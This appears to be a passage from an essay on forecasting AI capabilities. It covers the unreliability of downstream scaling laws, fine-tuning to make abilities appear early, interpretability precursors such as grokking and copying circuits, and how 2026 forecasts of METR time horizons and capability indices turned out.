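The same team forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software. It expected 54% with a simple test setup and 87% with the best one available. At the time of the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the team's simple setup and 62% with the best public one. Scores depend so much on the setup that a forecast naming only the benchmark and the date would be almost impossible to check.

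Other tasks may not follow any usable curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The same task could also show a steady trend in one study but not in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved steadily in a second, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues stress that they studied current practice and that better methods might make these relationships more reliable.

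In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that every task follows the same kind of curve. They trained a neural network on the histories of publicly available models and used it to predict later performance on each task from earlier results. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves.

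That is a real improvement, but an average error can hide the large misses that matter for early warning. A forecaster who missed 65 tasks by 1.5 points each and one more by 34 points would also have an average error of 1.99.

### Making an ability appear early

When every existing model scores at chance, there is no curve to extend. Snell and colleagues still got some information by fine-tuning weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and in still weaker ones when they used more examples.

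They described the jump with a line that stays flat and then rises:

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the model's pretraining loss and *B* is roughly the score from guessing. *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, and *A* is how fast accuracy rises as loss falls below *E*. Suppose *E* is 1.8, *B* is 25% and *A* is 100 points per unit of loss. Models with losses of 2.0 and 1.9 would both score 25%, and a model with a loss of 1.6 would score 45%.

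They fine-tuned saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and measured how *E* changed. They then extended that pattern back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning. They checked the prediction on larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks the predicted *E* was within 0.1 of the true value, which was their standard for success. An error of 0.1 isn't tiny, since OpenAI's loss, on a different text, fell by only 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra.

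Snell and colleagues could predict the jump in MMLU scores from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 1.9 for CommonsenseQA and 2.3 for CoLA, a grammar test.

Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of 4.3 gives about 19 months' notice and a factor of 1.9 gives about eight. Better methods shorten the notice by reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year, although their results for different model families range from no fall at all to fiftyfold. With both trends together, the notice is roughly six months for the larger factor and three months for the smaller.

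In a harder trial, Snell and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test, so the prediction remains unchecked.

Fine-tuning also requires someone to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it. This is feasible for known dangers like hacking, but not for an ability that nobody has thought of. Fine-tuning may also work less well for long tasks that combine many skills.

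### Signals inside the model

A model can change internally long before its test scores do. A clear example is grokking, in which a small model memorises its training examples and, much later, abruptly learns to handle new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

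The network soon got all the training pairs right, but it failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network added the numbers. It turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations, much as a clock adds hours. This method appeared in the network's output as waves at five frequencies.

They could then look for those frequencies in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies kept, and how much worse it did on its training data with them removed. Both measures began to change after about 1,400 passes, while the score on new pairs hardly changed until about 9,400. The sudden improvement came only when training cleared away the memorised answers, after the general method was already in place.

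There was a signal 8,000 passes before the jump, but the researchers found it only by studying the finished network. They acknowledged that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, reports that researchers typically take the completed mechanism apart first, then apply the resulting measure to earlier checkpoints.

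The timing of sudden gains may depend partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that language models gained abilities such as copying strings and completing patterns abruptly, at points that varied with the random numbers used to start training. Each ability appeared when the model learned to direct its attention to the right parts of the text, and copying that attention pattern into an earlier checkpoint produced the ability there too. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more often, so a trend across model sizes shows how likely a training run is to produce an ability, but not when it will appear.

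Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model would learn a simple kind of copying and, unusually, scored the predictions as forecasts. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Before a model can do this, one of its components has to learn to attend to the previous token. Howe used the formation of that component as the warning that the ability was coming.

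In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting values, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected a jump already under way.

Howe then held the rule fixed and tried it on new runs. The predicted interval, 300 steps wide, contained the moment the ability formed in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in 21 runs designed so that the ability could never form, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13%.

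Howe deliberately tested the rule on a new language where it was likely to fail. Looking at the previous token was useful for its own sake in this language, so the component formed whether or not copying could follow. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the ability was impossible. Requiring early signs of copying as well cut the false alarms to zero out of 10. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so the fixed gap of 975 steps did not hold either. A better rule was that the alarm comes about 84% of the way to the ability, and this held in five out of five further runs.

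Some of Howe's earlier tests, on grokking, are more worrying for monitoring frontier models. The forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps' warning on ordinary runs but no useful warning when the training method changed, and AI companies change their training methods all the time. Howe limits the claims to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already know, which excludes most of what governments and companies would like to be warned about.

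### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts of the overall score have been reasonably accurate so far. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 of their units a year, or about 13 points on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. They extended the trend line to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4, or roughly 192 on the public scale.

It is too early to judge that forecast, but the same line implies a score of about 161 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the record that month with 162.5, and Epoch AI's interval for that score was about 159 to 166. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI has since refitted the index and added benchmarks. It is also easy to pass, because any slope within the forecasters' 95% interval would have given a figure between 159 and 163.

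The same method did slightly worse in a harder test. When Ho and colleagues fitted the line using only models released before September 2024, its predictions for the following year were too low. They chose that date because reasoning models were about to appear, and every later record in their data came from a reasoning model. The earlier data contained nothing about the new training method, so the line could not have predicted the change in slope. A curved trend can predict an acceleration, but only the kind already built into its formula.

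Particular measures have been harder to forecast. In January 2026 Cotra predicted METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised that to 24 because progress might have sped up recently, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

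The immediate cause was METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On the old trend, the horizon should have grown from just under five hours to about six. But the interval around the estimate included six hours, so the new score alone did not rule out the old trend. Cotra also relied on other evidence, including agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

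The horizon reported in November was a working week. If that means 40 hours, it was at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well short of the revised one. Measured in doublings, it was closer to the January median than to the revised forecast. The comparison is imperfect, because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over. Still, it suggests that a forecaster can react too strongly to one surprising model.

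Cotra also gave a reason to expect the trend to accelerate. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into smaller pieces. If an AI system could reliably do 80-hour tasks, it might be able to do much larger projects by breaking them up, and its time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. Cotra based this forecast on how work is organised, not on the trend line. The acceleration has not clearly appeared. The doubling time reported in November was about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), which is no shorter than the 89 days METR had estimated in January for the period since 2024.

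Other forecasters changed their minds in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 but now expects faster progress. The author had thought time horizons would be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. A trend fitted to METR's tasks would reveal little about that gap, though the gap could determine which real projects AI can take on.

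In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The date moved partly because of new models and partly because the group had switched to METR's revised time horizons. These revisions are not independent evidence that trends run too low, since the forecasters were reacting to many of the same results. People are also more likely to write about a forecast when it has gone wrong.

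There is hardly any record of predictions from pretraining loss to check. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The remark also applies to Pachocki's forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which names no particular ability and so will look right if anything impressive appears in that range.

*Small-Scale Experiments* describes more hopeful research on loss, in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities when they had the same loss, even if their size and design differed. But companies change their training data from one generation to the next, so a table of abilities against loss that fits this year's models may not fit next year's.

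### Why confirmation comes late

The public trend line always lags behind the models that companies have already built, so its next point may represent a model that has existed for months. OpenAI's figures in November included a model it had not released, and Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

Releases are also months apart, and one high score could mean either a faster pace or a single good model. Suppose a company doubles its pace in January. In April it finishes the first model to benefit, and in June it releases that model, which looks like a lucky jump. A second model confirms the new trend in September. If the old pace was 14 points a year, the company has gained about nine extra points in the eight months before outsiders could be confident that its pace had changed.

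Analysts could raise the alarm after the first suspicious score, but they would often be wrong. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the method that caught an acceleration within three months also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when there was no acceleration. More false alarms are acceptable if the response is to ask a company a few questions than if it is to halt the company's training runs, which is much more disruptive.

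### The trend as a baseline

Defenders of trend lines can reply that a line that fails to predict a surprise is still useful for showing how large the surprise was. The earlier trend allowed Anthropic to calculate that Mythos Preview, besides setting a record, had arrived about five months early.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses that baseline in a forecast. In surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them 1.25 times as productive at one point and four times as productive seven months later. At face value, the extra productivity (the part above 1) was doubling about every two months. But staff had Mythos Preview by the second survey, and that model was above the company's long-term trend. To avoid treating the gain from one unusually good model as the normal rate of progress, the forecasters corrected for this and got a doubling time of about three and a half months.

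A baseline is useful only if someone states it, with a range, before the new result arrives. Cotra's January forecast had percentiles, so anyone can see how far off it was. The baseline also has to track the specific ability of interest. In a simple average of 41 benchmarks, a leap from 0% to 60% on one adds only 1.5 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from below 1% to 62.7% in six months of 2026, and a forecaster watching only a general index could have missed the change. Someone worried about hacking or biology therefore needs a separate trend for that ability, preferably based on tests that give partial credit.

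People also use trends as reassurance that something won't happen soon. That use fails earlier than the others. When revising the time-horizon forecast, Cotra put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10% and considered it much more likely in the following three to five years. But on whether it could be ruled out in the near term, Cotra wrote, "I don't see any solid trend we can extrapolate".
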